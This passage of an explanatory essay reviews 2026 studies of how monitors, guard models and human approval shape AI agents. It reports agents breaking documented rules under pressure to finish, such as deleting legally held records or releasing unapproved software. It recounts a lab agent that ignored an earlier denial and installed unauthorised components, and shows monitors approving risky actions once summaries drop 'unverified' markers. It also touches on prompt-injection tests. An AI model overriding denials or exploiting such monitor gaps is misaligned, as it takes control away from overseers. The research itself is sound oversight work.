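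In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that can approve a plan, refuse it or send it back for revision with written feedback on the user's intent, the agent's reasoning and the proposed action. They tested it on agents that had a legitimate task but read a planted instruction in a tool's output. They also tested an older system, ToolSafe, which responds to a risky call with a generic suggestion to try safer tools.

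An agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 10% of its tasks with ToolSafe and 81% with the new guard, while the share of attacks that succeeded was 5% and 6% respectively. When the researchers put ToolSafe's guard model into their own framework, completion rose only to 13%, so the chance to revise a plan wasn't enough by itself. The two guard models differ in their training, decisions and advice, and this comparison doesn't show how much each difference mattered. But the results suggest that a monitor can prevent about as much harm with far less disruption if it identifies which part of a plan is the problem.

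### Whether agents use the content of a reason

An agent might change course after any interruption, whatever the message contains. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by corrupting the explanations given to the agent. In the paper's system, a language model forecasts the consequences of each action, and a gate blocks actions that look too risky. The agent then reads the forecast and revises its plan.

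The researchers damaged or replaced the forecasts in five ways. Four of these kept the original decision to allow or block the action. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B on simulated digital office work. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| What the agent experienced | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts or blocks | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal blocks and explanations | 85.1 | 82.4 |
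| Normal blocks, irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Blocks and explanations both reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Safety was slightly higher when the explanations were irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use what a forecast contains. They seem right about the safety gain, which probably came from the blocks. But task completion fell by more than ten points with irrelevant explanations, so the agent was apparently getting something useful from the relevant ones. The irrelevant version also left out the suggested actions, which may have been the useful part. The customer-service experiment fits this reading, since no forbidden call ran with either kind of denial and reasons only changed what the agent did afterwards.

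An agent that does little work can get a high safety score because it breaks few rules. In the last row, reversing the forecasts made the gate block harmless actions and allow risky ones. The agent completed hardly any work, and its safety score was the highest in the table.

In another version, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the office tests, four models changed their next action after 88% to 95% of the forecasts they requested, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was never above 20%. Most changes after a warning were therefore not corrections, so an overseer can't assume that an agent has understood the rule just because it acts differently after a flag.

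In some recorded runs, an agent took a zero-risk forecast as confirmation that an action was safe and carried it out without checking further. The forecasting models often missed real risks, particularly several steps ahead, so the absence of a warning was weak evidence of safety.

### Silent, trusting and questioning users

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, studied what agents do when the user stays quiet during a long task. They wrote three tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule:

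- Bring a store of records below its size limit, although this means deleting records under a legal hold.
- Release a new version of some software, although the release manager hasn't approved it.
- Send a partner a customer list, although a privacy policy excludes some of the customers on it.

The agent could always stop and report the problem. In all but one condition, the researchers told it to continue until the job was done and repeated this up to six times if it tried to stop early. In four conditions, a simulated user also replied each time the agent finished a step. Each of four models did 288 runs, 16 for each combination of three tasks and six conditions. Three of the four are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule.

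| Condition | Three open-weight models | One commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added pressure to finish | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, pressure to finish | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Pressure, and a note that the user did not respond | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Pressure, and a user who says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Pressure, and a user who says they trust the agent | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Pressure, and a user who asks the agent to justify its last action | 41.7% | 2.1% |

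Lee and colleagues group the silent, agreeing and trusting users as "quiet". For the open-weight models, the average violation rate was 53.7% under these users and 41.7% under the questioning user, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But under the silent user alone, the agents broke the rule in 68 of 144 runs, compared with 60 of 144 under the questioning user, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference between the quiet and questioning users comes from the trusting user. The experiment is therefore better evidence against encouraging an agent without checking its work than against silence itself.

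The effect also depended on the task. In the task with records under legal hold, open-weight models broke the rule in 66.7% of runs with the trusting user, 37.5% with the silent one and 20.8% with the questioning one. In the customer-list task, the rate was 33.3% with both the trusting and the questioning user.

Each task's documentation gave the rule, so the experiment measures whether agents follow a stated rule, not how they infer an unknown one from silence. An agent that deletes protected records after hearing nothing may have concluded that the deletion is permitted, but it may instead have put the user's instruction above the documentation or stopped attending to the rule as the task went on. The purchasing agent's limit is unwritten, so these violation rates don't show how it would interpret a missing flag.

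The questions may have worked by bringing the documented rule back into the agent's reasoning. A further test gives this idea some support. When agents working without a user were told to keep a running note of what they were doing, why, and what each decision was based on, violations across three models fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% under a questioning user. One of the three models wrote its notes in every run and still broke the rules exactly as often as before, so writing down reasons doesn't guarantee that they affect the decision.

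### When a missing warning passes for authorisation

Monitors can misread silence as well. In many agent systems, a monitor judges an action from a summary of earlier messages instead of the originals. An agent might write that another agent says a purchase is authorised, but that nobody has verified this. If the summary shortens this to "the purchase is authorised", nothing in it shows the monitor that the claim still needs checking.

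In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested eleven language models as monitors, using 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. The table shows how often four of the models approved these actions.

| Monitor | Claim marked as unverified | No marker | Claim marked as verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
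| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

These monitors treated a claim with no marker almost the same as a verified one. Six of the other models approved most of the actions even when the marker was present, so its absence could add fewer approvals.

Ordinary software loses such markers even when no one attacks it. When Hu had five models compress notes for storage in an agent's memory, the compressed notes lost the marker's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Five summarising models lost it in 10% to 13% of cases.

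Hu then passed the claims through a summariser and a memory compressor before a monitor saw them. With the marker intact, Llama-3.1-8B had approved 5% of the risky actions and rejected 57% of a set of safe ones. After both steps, it approved 81% of the risky actions and rejected none of the safe ones. In the earlier formula, d fell from 0.95 to 0.19 and f from 0.57 to zero. Silence from this monitor would have lowered an agent's 10% suspicion to about 1.3% before the change, but only to about 8.3% afterwards. Hu tested only the monitor's decisions, but an agent that acted on them would get no sign that silence had become much weaker evidence.

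A more faithful summariser kept some wording about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others stayed vulnerable or began to reject legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, so that preserving it doesn't depend on a model's wording.

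An agent in a university laboratory made a similar mistake over a single word. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from system records. The agent had recommended installing a programming tool. A second agent, which handled oversight, objected, and the lead researcher decided against installing it. The oversight agent then explicitly told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

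Six hours later, the researcher forwarded an article about the same tool for discussion and asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a problem with the lab's software. The researcher replied "continué", which in their conversations usually meant "keep talking". The agent said that it would go ahead with the researcher's approval and began installing the tool in the same turn. Within twelve minutes it had added 107 unauthorised components, overwritten the list of its existing skills, and tried to run a command that required administrator rights. It stopped when the researcher noticed and told it to.

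The agent had already received a denial, so it didn't have to infer a rule. But the denial existed only as an earlier message, and nothing in the software enforced it. The agent's general instructions also conflicted, encouraging resourcefulness while telling it to ask when uncertain. This is one incident, and Cuadros and Maiga don't claim to know exactly what caused it. They recommend that the system automatically enforce earlier refusals, and that an ambiguous remark never count as permission for a consequential action. For the purchasing agent, the system could keep a denied supplier on a blocked list until the manager removes it, whatever anyone says later in the conversation.

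### What it costs to say more

Having a person explicitly approve each permitted action resolves the ambiguity of silence only if that person is paying attention. Late in a session, the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands. If such a reviewer never rejects a safe command, an approval multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.95, the same as silence from a monitor with d = 0.05, so the agent would learn almost nothing from each approval.

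Many people eventually stop reviewing individual actions. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Trębacz and colleagues describe similar behaviour at OpenAI, where some users responded to frequent prompts by giving Codex unrestricted access. A sizeable minority had permanently approved every command that begins with the name of one popular programming language.

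An agent or permission system that learns from approvals could learn the wrong rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on an agent's requests. How closely practitioners scrutinized a request depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. If a manager approves fifty small orders in a row, the fiftieth approval may mainly show that the manager wants the prompts to stop.

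Writing detailed permissions in advance would spare the manager these prompts, but it may let more overreach through. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. People had also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

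Asking an agent for its reasons is less passive than approving its requests, and it needn't worsen the agent's performance. On a set of difficult optimisation problems, agents scored 76.5 with Lee and colleagues' questioning user and an average of 76.0 with the quiet ones. But the user has to follow the work closely enough to question the agent after every step, which Lee and colleagues call a heavy demand. In the terms of partial monitoring, this effort increases the loss from each question.

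Automated explanations use computing power rather than human attention. In Zhao and colleagues' office tests, an agent without forecasts used about 135,000 tokens per task. Adding a guard that forecast the consequences of the agent's actions, explained its objections and checked each revision raised the total to about 850,000. Much of that went to forecasts and repeated planning, so a short reason from a monitor that has already reached a decision should use far fewer tokens.

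Some evaluators deliberately withhold a monitor's findings from the agent, because an agent that recognises monitoring may change its behaviour. However, Lu (2026) accepts in *Safe AI Evaluation* that the findings then can't directly correct the agent.

If an overseer does want the agent to learn, explaining denials is probably the best use of limited attention, because denials can be far rarer than approvals, as in the Auto-review snapshot. Salerno and colleagues also suggest letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. After denying the $700 printer, the manager could choose between "not this order" and "no orders from new suppliers". Ruling out new suppliers would save the agent from testing them one at a time, while rejecting only the order would let it know that it needn't avoid suppliers it is allowed to use.
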